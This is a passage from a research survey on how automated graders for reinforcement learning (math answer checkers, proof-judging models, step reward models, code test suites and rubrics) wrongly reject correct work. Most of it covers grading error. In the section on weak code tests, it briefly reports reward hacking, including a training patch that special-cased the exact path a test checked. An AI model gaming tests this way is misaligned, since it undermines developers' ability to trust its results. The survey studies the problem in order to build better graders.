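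A more recent check found no wrong rejections. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to compare answers with the key, and first tested it on 114 constructed cases from MATH-500. Its only mistake was accepting an empty answer. But only 48 of the cases were correct answers, and 30 of those copied the key exactly. The other 18 varied the notation or spacing. A judge that wrongly rejected 15% of such variants would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 18. In the main experiment, one call to the judge failed on a real answer, and the evaluation counted that answer as wrong.

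### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

All the recall figures so far use the answer key as the standard, so they measure the checker's errors but not errors in the key. GPT-4o, for instance, labelled an answer correct if it matched the key, so a right answer to a question with a wrong key counted as wrong.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct answers in a dataset meant to contain only wrong ones. Shao and colleagues had built the dataset to test whether a model can learn from wrong labels. For the labels, they used a Qwen model's answers to mathematics questions, keeping only those that did not match the key. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these labels and found that 8 were correct.

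They then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each question, Math-Verify compared the "wrong" label with that list, and GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed. Zhu and Kang inspected samples of 100 by hand, revised GPT-5's instructions where it had made mistakes, and found no errors in the final sample. They removed the 16.4% of "wrong" labels that they found to be correct, which left 12,769 questions.

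The 16.4% is probably a low estimate. If it were the true share, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. Zhu and Kang write "at least 16%". Both this figure and the 38.5% in Xu and colleagues' audit are shares of rejected answers, not the proportion of answer keys that are wrong.

Shao and colleagues had reported that training on entirely wrong labels came within 5% of training on clean ones on MATH-500. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct labels from the supposedly wrong set, the gap was 9%.

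More than half of the 16.4% came from incomplete answer keys. For 9.0% of the labels, the question had several valid answers but the key listed only one. The rest came from checkers that failed to match equivalent answers written in different forms. Zhu and Kang consider these matching errors an engineering problem that developers can often fix, and bad annotations the more persistent obstacle. Outside mathematics, annotations can be much worse. When Zhu and Kang corrected a sample of 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries, they had to change 372 (62%).

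A wrong answer key harms training differently from an incomplete one. When the key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer to the question and accepts only responses that give the same wrong answer as the key. If the policy sometimes gives that answer, Youden's J for the question is negative, and training pushes the policy towards giving it more often.

A checker can reject correct answers when a question has several and the answer key doesn't list them all. Suppose a question asks for a right triangle whose sides are whole numbers, and the key lists only 3, 4, 5. A response of 5, 12, 13 is also correct, but better parsing won't get it accepted, because it is a different answer, not the same answer in another form. A model that tries small numbers in order will find the first triangle, while one that starts from a general formula may well arrive at the second. The checker therefore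 consistently rewards one approach and penalises the other, even though it checks only the final answer.

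## Are unusual proofs and reasoning steps marked down?

Judge models do mark down some correct proofs, but no study appears to have measured whether this happens more often when a proof uses an unusual method. There is only indirect evidence: instructing a judge to penalise departures from the expected solution lowers its grades, and experts have found correct proofs that a judge scored near zero. On average, though, most judges tested on written proofs give grades that are too high.

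### How a judge model grades a proof

In the simplest setup, the judge receives the problem and the proof and decides whether the proof is correct. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key, so the judge has to find any errors in the argument itself. Developers usually also give it a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. ProofAutoGrader, described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its developers still used human experts for their main results because they did not consider automatic graders a full substitute.

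*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these setups. Its dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts graded each proof from 0 to 7, using marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the reference solutions. The experts were told to treat the scheme as a guide and give credit for valid alternatives.

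One of these schemes shows how a reference can shape a grade. The problem, from the 2025 US olympiad, is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The reference solution relies on the lemma that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have only distinct real roots. It proves the lemma with Rolle's theorem and again with Descartes' rule of signs, and the scheme awards two points for a complete proof by either method. A third proof could use Newton's inequalities, which relate each coefficient to its neighbours when all the roots are real. That proof would be just as valid, but a judge that applied the scheme literally would give it no points because it doesn't resemble the reference closely enough.

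This problem is more likely to affect unfinished proofs. Experts who reviewed the generated schemes noticed that the schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one problem, the human-written scheme instead based partial credit on the strength of the bound the student had proved. A student who proved a weaker bound by another method would earn points under the human scheme but perhaps none under the generated one.

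GRPO compares each proof's score with the group's average, so training can penalize an unusual proof even when it earns partial credit. If the group averages 6 out of 7, a valid proof that loses two points for its method scores 5 and gets a negative advantage.

Developers try to prevent such losses through the judge's instructions. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the reference as one of possibly several valid solutions and the marking scheme as advisory. In *QED-Nano* (2026), the judge must match the steps of a different valid method to the checkpoints that play the same logical role. *RefGrader* (2025) is stricter, testing alternative main steps for "structural equivalence" and giving them no credit if their justification is incomplete.

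Matching steps to checkpoints works well for the proof with Newton's inequalities, which replaces one lemma and keeps the rest of the solution. It is harder to apply to a proof that never needs the lemma, because no step in that proof serves the same purpose as the lemma.

### What a reference does to the grade

The table shows how far three judges' average scores were above or below the experts' scores in Ma and colleagues' test, in points out of 7.

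| Judge receives the problem, the proof and | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | +0.92 | +1.03 | +1.50 |
| a reference solution | +0.48 | +0.80 | +1.29 |
| a marking scheme | −0.38 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| both | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.63 |

Without a reference or scheme, all three judges were too generous, mostly to poor proofs. On proofs that the experts had scored 0–2, o3 was 1.7 points too high. Adding the reference and scheme raised the scores of good proofs, by 0.8 points for o3 on those that the experts had scored 5–7. So a reference does not make a judge harsher towards good proofs in general. It could still make a judge harsher towards good proofs that take a different route, but Ma and colleagues did not report scores for those separately.

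In their closest test of whether a judge rejects proofs because of their method, they changed only the judge's instructions. Under one version, the judge could match valid alternatives to equivalent checkpoints. Under the strict version, it had to penalise any deviation from the scheme. The strict version lowered the average score by 0.30 points for o3, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.37 for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

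These averages cover all proofs, so the loss for an unusual proof could be much larger. If one proof in ten departed from the scheme and the strict wording affected only those, each would lose three points or more. But the strict wording probably also removed undeserved credit from wrong proofs, since it made Gemini and o4-mini more accurate overall and only o3 less accurate. A developer who chose the instructions by average accuracy would pick the strict version for Gemini and o4-mini, the two more lenient judges, and might not notice if it penalised valid alternative proofs.

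The choice of grading scheme matters too. When Ma and colleagues replaced the original schemes with newly generated ones but kept the same proofs and judge, the share of o3's grades within a point of the experts' fell from 76.5% to about 70%.

Wrong proofs give the clearest sign that resemblance affects grades. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best grader, an ensemble of five o3 runs called ProofGrader, had often differed from the experts by two points or more. Some of these proofs had a false central claim but received high scores because their layout mirrored the marking scheme.

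### Correct proofs rejected and wrong proofs accepted

ProofGrader scored 12.2% of all proofs too low by more than a point and 10.8% too high by more than a point. Most of the proofs were only partly correct, so these percentages are not error rates in the sense used for answer checkers.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how often yes-or-no verdicts rejected correct proofs and accepted incorrect ones. They used IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 olympiad-level solutions with human grades, and counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. Their method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. The table compares this method with a single check, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. The 34% is calculated from the paper's combined score.

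| Procedure | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 8% | 34% |
| Up to seven checks, rejecting at the first reported error | 15% | 18% |

Extra checks catch more errors, but each one can also reject a correct proof. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of correct proofs, seven independent checks would together reject about 13% of them.

Some of these apparent false negatives were mistakes in the human grades. Huang, Tang and colleagues read a selection of proofs that human graders had marked correct but their method had rejected, and sorted the judges' objections by severity.

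| Judge | Critical error that the human graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If these cases are typical and only unfounded objections count, GPT-5-mini's false-negative rate is closer to 3% than 15%. Nearly all of the smaller Qwen model's objections were unfounded, so its wrong rejections were real errors. The reviewers were testing their own method and had the judge's objection to guide them, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also did not record whether the unfounded objections were to unusual methods.

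Model judges were also generous when grading university-level mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs by five models. The experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores given by Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the experts' by up to 0.18, and those given by Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36.

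An average like this can hide wrong rejections, because generous grades for bad proofs offset them. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. It therefore rejected at most about 14% of the good proofs, and that many only if every proof it failed was good.

The experts' instructions make this dataset suitable for studying unusual proofs. A researcher would only need to label which proofs depart from the reference and compare the judges' false-negative rates on those proofs with their rates on the rest.

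Some unusual proofs also break the rules of the task. Ma and colleagues told their proof-writing models to use only well-known theorems and warned that a proof relying on an obscure research result would score zero. A judge that fails such a proof is applying the rule correctly, so the rejection is not a false negative, though in training it would still make the method rarer.

### Rejections on hard problems

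Judges without a reference reject far more correct work on hard problems than on easy ones. Gupta and Joshi cite rejection rates of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest, from an experiment in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

Zhou and colleagues collected 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Fifteen models attempted each problem 64 times, and their average success rate determined the problem's difficulty. GPT-4o then judged a selection of the responses without a reference answer. To study GPT-4o's wrong rejections, they sampled 5,000 correct responses from each level of difficulty.

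GPT-4o tended to work out its own solution and compare the response with it. On hard problems, its solution was often wrong, so it rejected correct responses. Another model analyzed the false negatives on the hard problems and found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of them. So leaving out the reference doesn't remove reference bias, because the judge may use its own, less accurate solution as the reference.

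The other 61% need a different explanation. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer was right, and nearly half of their problems were multiple choice. On the hardest questions, some right answers will come from guesses or faulty reasoning. A judge that rejects one of these may have correctly found fault with the reasoning, even though the answer is right. The 49% therefore probably overstates how often GPT-4o rejected sound work, and it does not show whether the rejected responses used unusual methods. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict also accepted more correct responses as the problems got easier.

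Ma and colleagues found that o3, grading without a reference or scheme, scored proofs 1.4 points too high on problems it could not solve. This is compatible with the result from Zhou and colleagues, which it seems to contradict, because the two describe different groups of responses. Most proofs of problems that o3 cannot solve are poor, so nearly all the grading errors there can only be too generous. Zhou and colleagues looked at correct responses separately, which revealed the wrong rejections. A judge can therefore be lenient on average and still reject many of the few correct solutions to a hard problem, which carry the most training signal.

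### Reward models that score whole solutions

A reward model outputs a number instead of a written verdict, and developers can turn it into a verifier by choosing a cutoff score. Model-based graders are generally lenient, but Gupta and Joshi cite one reward model, Nvidia's AceMath-7B-RM, as an exception. It rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) made the original measurement in *Noise-corrected GRPO* because they needed error rates to correct for grading errors during training. They took about 1,500 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, left half of the correct answers unchanged and altered numbers in the other half to make them wrong. A second reward model, based on Llama 3.1, rejected 32.4% of the correct answers and accepted 21.6% of the wrong ones.

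A rejection rate of 39.2% is strikingly high for problems this easy, but it depends on the cutoff. A lower cutoff would accept more correct answers and probably more wrong ones. The correct responses also appear to have been the dataset's own answers, not samples from the model in training, and a reward model may score those samples differently. El Mansouri and colleagues reported one rate for all correct responses, so the figure does not distinguish the effect of an answer's form from the effect of its method.

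### Step graders and unusual steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution, and their training data can bias them toward familiar methods. Some of the data comes from people who mark steps as right or wrong. A cheaper approach is to have a model continue the solution several times from a given step and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer.

These automatic labels depend on how often the model can finish a solution from a step, as well as on whether the step is valid. In the dice question, seven of eight continuations might succeed from a first step that starts the remainder argument. A first step that sets up a generating function, which encodes the possible sums as powers of a variable, is equally correct. But if the model completes that method in only one of eight continuations, the step gets a label of 0.125. A grader trained on such labels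 would learn to give the unusual opening a low score.

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports that existing process reward models generally use a single score to reflect both whether a step contains an error and whether it helps to reach a solution. Its own model, PathFinder-PRM, first checks a step for mathematical errors and inconsistencies, then uses the result to score it. Checking for errors separately makes it possible to tell a wrong step from a valid one that the grader scores as unpromising.

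Wording also affects scores. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that trained a policy against a process reward model. When the responses were rephrased, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The grader had been rewarding the policy's writing style, so valid reasoning in another style could score lower.

### Steps that the model later corrects

Language models often try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Whether the final solution gets credit depends on what the grader does after the mistake.

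*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels each partial solution rather than each step on its own. Once a partial solution contains an error, every longer version of it also counts as erroneous, because later steps usually build on the mistake and it is unclear what it would mean for them to be correct. The grader in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) similarly gives a score that drops at the first error and stays low. This approach suits a solution that builds on its mistake, but it penalises one that discards the mistake and starts again.

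The effect on training can be large. DeepSeekMath's rule adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. The table applies this rule to an invented four-step solution, in which a good step scores +1 and a bad one −1.

| Step | Score if the grader judges each step alone | Advantage | Score if an error marks all later steps | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid setup | +1 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
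| Mistake | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Correction | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct conclusion | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

When a grader marks every step after an error as wrong, training discourages the correction along with the mistake. Judging each step separately avoids this, but then the mistake gets a positive advantage because good steps follow it.

Labels based on continuations make the reverse mistake of marking a wrong step correct when the model usually repairs it and reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model reread the solution for self-corrections and decide whether the step itself was wrong. The language model is instructed not to count a later correction of something else against the step. This is reasonable for labeling a single step, since the discarded step was wrong. But if the developer then scores the whole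 solution by its worst step, a solution in which the model fixed its own mistake is wrongly rejected.

The direct evidence on self-correction consists of individual cases from proof graders. DeepSeek-R1's solution to a 2023 Asia Pacific olympiad problem began with incorrect equations and a false claim, then restarted and gave a valid argument. The experts graded the final argument, whereas ProofGrader penalized the early errors heavily. This pattern can bring a fully correct proof's score close to zero, and Ma and colleagues list it among the common causes of low scores. They do not say how often it occurred, so the false-negative rate for self-corrected solutions is still unmeasured.

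### Formal proof checkers

A formal checker avoids these problems because it checks the proof against the rules of logic, not against another proof. If the lemma about consecutive zero coefficients were stated in Lean, the kernel would accept a complete proof by Rolle's theorem, Descartes' rule or Newton's inequalities, even if the proof were long and clumsy.

The policy may still learn to use some methods more than others. Lean has a large library of proved theorems, and a proof that can use them is easier to write than one that needs its background results proved first. Training will favour the easier proof because it succeeds more often, even though the checker accepts any valid proof.

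The main weakness is that the formal statement may differ from the problem its author meant to pose. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement (a − b) + b = a is therefore false whenever b is larger than a, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic. If a problem's author overlooks this and asks for a proof of that statement, no proof can pass. The opposite mistake is to write conditions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof passes without solving the intended problem.

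Both mistakes occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements and unprovable ones. The auditors confirmed 398 of them by machine. Automatic translation into formal language adds errors too. In one system the survey describes, a model translates an answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct.

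If a statement is unprovable, every rollout scores zero whatever method it uses, so the problem gives no reward signal. A biased judge that rejects one valid method, by contrast, shifts the policy towards other methods.

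## When do code tests fail working programs?

Tests fail a working program when they require something the task left open. They may accept only one of several valid outputs, depend on a name or implementation detail the task never mentioned, or check behaviour nobody asked for. In training data from programming contests, tests commonly compare a program's output with a single stored answer even when other answers are valid. The evidence on unstated requirements comes mainly from benchmarks that developers use to compare finished models, where between a quarter and a third of tasks seem to be affected.

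### Problems with more than one correct output

Suppose a contest problem asks for an order in which to do three jobs, where jobs 1 and 2 must both come before job 3. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 are both correct. One standard algorithm repeatedly takes the next job whose prerequisites are done, and it prints 1, 2, 3. Another starts at job 1 and lists each job only after listing the jobs that depend on it, which gives 3, 1, 2. It then reverses the list and prints 2, 1, 3. A test that stores only "1 2 3" rejects every correct program that uses the second algorithm. The test therefore favours one method even though it checks only the output, as an incomplete answer key does in mathematics.

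With n jobs there can be as many as n! valid orders, which is too many to store. Programming contests instead use a special judge, a small program written for one problem to check whether the contestant's output meets the requirements for the given input. Here it would check that every job appears once, after all its prerequisites.

Training datasets often lack these programs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran the tests from an older dataset, CodeContests, on 1.72 million contest submissions whose correctness was already known. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. A policy training on one of those problems would rarely be rewarded for a correct program.

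Correct programs failed either because special judges were missing or because test inputs were invalid. Many CodeContests tests were made by altering existing inputs, which can break the rules that a problem statement guarantees. An altered input for the job problem might require job 1 before job 2 and also job 2 before job 1. No valid order exists, so the stored output is meaningless and a correct program may crash. Only 67.1% of the generated tests obeyed their problem's rules, and a single invalid test can make a correct program fail.

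For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had language models write programs that generate new inputs, check them against each problem's rules and judge the outputs. They compared training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the old tests and with the new ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the new tests raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. The new tests were also designed to catch more incorrect programs, so fewer rejections of correct programs may explain only part of the gain.

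### Training with and without special judges

*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of special judges. A large Qwen model classified 14.57% of 34,757 Python training problems as needing one. About four-fifths of those problems have several valid outputs, and the rest allow a small numerical error. An exact comparison with the stored output rejected 59% of the reference solutions to the problems classified as needing a special judge. If each problem has one reference solution, the comparison fails a known correct program on about 8.6% of the dataset.

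ScaleBox, a system for running and grading code, uses a language model to write the missing judges. Each judge is a program that reads the input, the stored output and the submission's output, then accepts or rejects the submission's output. ScaleBox tests the judge on a reference solution, which it should accept, and on empty or known wrong outputs, which it should reject. If the judge gets any of these wrong, the model writes another. During training, the judge runs only when the submission's output doesn't exactly match the stored output, which saves computing time.

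Zheng and colleagues compared the generated judges with human-written ones on 27 difficult contest problems. Judges written by DeepSeek-V3.2, which they also used in the training experiment, accepted 90% of correct submissions and rejected 86.5% of wrong ones. An output that exactly matches a valid stored output cannot be wrong, so special judges remove false negatives but introduce some false positives.

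The training experiment used GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows its accuracy on two editions of LiveCodeBench.

| Training problems | Grader | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25.1% | 27.2% |
| 1,200 whose reference solution fails an exact comparison | Exact comparison | 27.2% | 27.9% |
| The same 1,200 | Special judges | 33.2% | 32.4% |
| 26,000 of all kinds | Exact comparison | 37.2% | 34.1% |
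| The same 26,000 | Exact comparison, then special judges where needed | 38.2% | 36.0% |

On the 1,200 problems, special judges nearly quadrupled the gain from training on version 5. Zheng and colleagues had picked those problems because exact comparison fails on them, so this is close to the largest effect to expect. On the full set, where about one problem in ten needs a special judge, special judges led to roughly three more solved problems on each version, a difference that could be due to chance.

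Generated judges can still be too rigid. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests each judge by having a language model produce wrong outputs that look right and valid outputs that differ from the reference. If the judge misclassifies either kind, the model revises the judge. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on problems where checking an answer is difficult, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

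### Requirements that the task never stated

A contest test only runs a program and checks its output. Tests for larger software projects often call individual functions, so they can depend on how a programmer organised the code. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects, gives a model a real bug report or feature request and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), which must pass hidden tests. The project's developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, without other fixes in mind.

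One task, pylint-4551, is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, but the name isn't in the task description. A patch that does the same work in a function with a different name fails with an import error before any test checks the diagrams.

In another task, sympy-18199, the tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. The original change fixed three problems in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, but the description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

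Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit published in February. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, partly to remove those with unfair tests. For the audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

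The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required particular implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked functions the task hadn't requested, as in the sympy task. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. The safer figure for tests that reject correct submissions is 54.3%, the narrow and wide tests together. The post's summary gives 59.4%, but the detailed section shows that this total also includes faults in the problem description.

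Neither percentage applies to the whole benchmark. Unfair tests make models fail, so they are overrepresented in a sample of tasks that a model often failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the audit. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That would be the overall rate only if none of the other 362 tasks had a fault, and some probably do, because a test that accepts o3's patch can still reject a different correct one.

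### Estimates for whole benchmarks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the overall rate by giving two language models the description and tests of every task and asking whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. A task counted as overspecified if both models answered yes. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this procedure caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

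Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They took 2,186 patches for flagged tasks from the 30 best submissions, all of which had failed only the hidden tests for the fix, and had a model loosen any test requirements that the task had not stated. With the looser tests, 61% of the patches passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed patches then passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches, since some that passed may be wrong in the part that the looser tests ignore.

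Their scale also comes closest to separating form from method. A middle score means the tests accept only one of several reasonable visible results, such as one exact wording of an error message. The top score means they check how the programmer wrote the fix, for instance by calling a private function. In one flagged task, a Django text filter fails on a special kind of string. A programmer could repair the filter, but the tests also add two special integers without using the filter, so they pass only if the fix changes the underlying objects. The top score went to 39 tasks (8%) in SWE-bench Verified and 115 of the 731 public tasks (16%) in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. These shares overstate how often tests reject a fix for its method, because the top score also covers tests that require names the task doesn't mention, such as `get_annotation`.

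A model can pass such tests by recalling the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and in its reasoning the model recalled the Django release that introduced it. In a training set, tests like these would favour patches where the model happened to guess or remember the right detail over other correct patches.

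OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

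That estimate does cover the whole benchmark, but it misses any broken task that got past the filter. It also includes tasks whose tests are too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' figure is roughly 25% and the agents' roughly 23%, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions.

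Other counts of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro depend on how a flaw is defined. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the benchmark, but their false alarms could not be measured there because no tasks were known to be fair. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%), including 141 (19% of the benchmark) mainly because of unstated requirements. One task told the model to report an app by its folder name, `Sample.app`, while the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instructions state that the `.app` ending must be removed.

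About half of the 480 changes concerned the grading software. In one fault unrelated to the tests' content, the test runner could start up to 128 parallel processes for a small file, crash, and report that no tests had run. Many of the other changes only narrowed which tests the software runs, so the 66% is far above the rate of wrong rejections. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which suggests that faulty tasks had caused many of the earlier failures by strong models.

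*Decided or Open?* (2026) describes an easy way to detect faults in the grading software. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and a complete copy should pass. The share of complete copies recorded as failures therefore estimates how often the software fails correct patches. The method cannot reveal tests that are unfair to alternative fixes, because an exact copy meets even the tests' unstated requirements.

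### Tests written by language models

Developers increasingly have models write tests, either to create new training tasks or to strengthen weak test suites. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks whose existing tests accepted wrong patches. Each new test was supposed to fail a particular wrong patch. Rajan first ran the new tests on the reference patch, which is the fix written by the project's own developers. Of the 105 tests that produced a verdict, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Six of the faulty tests were examined more closely and had ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

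The sample has only 11 tasks, and newer models may do better. But a rate near 61.9% in a training suite would still seriously harm training, because a test that rejects the reference patch will usually reject every other correct patch too. Developers can find such tests before training by running them on the reference patch.

A test that passes that check may still reject other correct solutions. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches from many models. They used the official tests to determine which patches were correct.

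| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 80% |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught more wrong patches than any other model, but it rejected or failed to grade half of the correct ones. One of its tests was for a bug that stopped the web server Caddy from starting when an option listed several network addresses. The reference patch passed, but a correct patch failed because the test also required an error message when the option was empty, which the bug report had not requested. These acceptance rates are probably lower than they would be on typical tasks, because Lu and colleagues left out tasks whose bugs the models could easily reproduce.

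A model that learns to write tests could learn to reject correct patches too if its reward depended only on catching wrong ones. *ExecCritic* (2026) avoids this by training the test writer on balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of correct patches accepted and the share of wrong patches rejected, so a test that rejects everything scores only 50%.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

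Research on code graders has concentrated on tests that are too weak. One reason, according to Aggarwal and Hu, is that a wrong patch that passes proves the test is weak, while a failed patch proves nothing until someone has decided whether it was correct. Weak tests can also reward a policy for cheating. Rajan found that the tests behind two public training sets accepted wrong fixes in a small percentage of the cases examined, including a patch that made an exception for the exact path a test checked.

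On SWE-bench Verified, tests seem to accept wrong patches about as often as they reject correct ones. In Wu and colleagues' SWE-ABS project, stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The patches came from 30 leading submissions, so each lost about 73 on average. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened unfair tests, each of the 30 submissions they studied gained between 33 and 60 accepted patches. The comparison is rough, because the stronger tests may have rejected some correct patches, the loosened tests may have accepted some wrong ones, and the two groups of submissions may differ.

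Adding tests to catch faulty programs can also cause working ones to fail. Wu and colleagues note that if a patch must pass every test, a longer suite can accept only the same patches or fewer. The newly rejected patches may still be correct. SWE-ABS found added tests tied to the behaviour of the reference patch in 53 of 500 tasks, and these tests had to be revised or deleted.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar problem in a training suite. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version adds roughly a hundred more. Zhang collected 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded during training but the added tests rejected, and could verify only 48% as wrong. The added tests may have rejected many acceptable programs, which could help explain why training on them instead of the originals improved accuracy by only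 0.2 points.

Nobody appears to have measured how often tests reject correct patches in training tasks built from real software projects. Rajan examined such tasks but looked for wrong patches that pass, and the audits of correct patches that fail cover only benchmarks. The rates of 23% and 30% are still a reason to expect wrong rejections in these training sets, because developers make the tasks in much the same way as SWE-bench, by pairing a bug report with tests from the original change. Rajan also found two training tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work from that change.

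## How do rubrics treat good answers their authors did not foresee?

A rubric can require something the task does not need, just as a code test can require a particular function name, and a good answer that omits it loses points. No study appears to have measured how often this happens in training. The nearest evidence comes from a benchmark of German law exams, where a judge model's assessments differed most from human graders' on presentation and on results reached by alternative reasoning. Research on rubrics in training has focused on the opposite error, giving credit to poor answers, but it also helps explain why unforeseen good answers can lose points.

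### From a reference answer to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions that an answer checker cannot grade. For each of about 40,000 questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the label determined the weight. In the basic version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

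One of the published rubrics is for a question about a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies the base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by the patient's weight and by 0.3. This gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the answer recommends starting with only about 150 mEq for safety.

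Another formula uses the patient's measured bicarbonate level, 5 mEq per litre. Raising it to 10 takes 0.5 × 65 × (10 − 5), or about 160 mEq. Suppose one response uses this formula, recommends 150 mEq and explains why a partial correction is safer. A second response uses the expected formula but misplaces a decimal point and recommends 15 mEq. The table shows the scores these two invented responses would get under the published criteria and weights.

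| Criterion | Weight | Other formula, right dose | Expected formula, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 5 | No | Yes |
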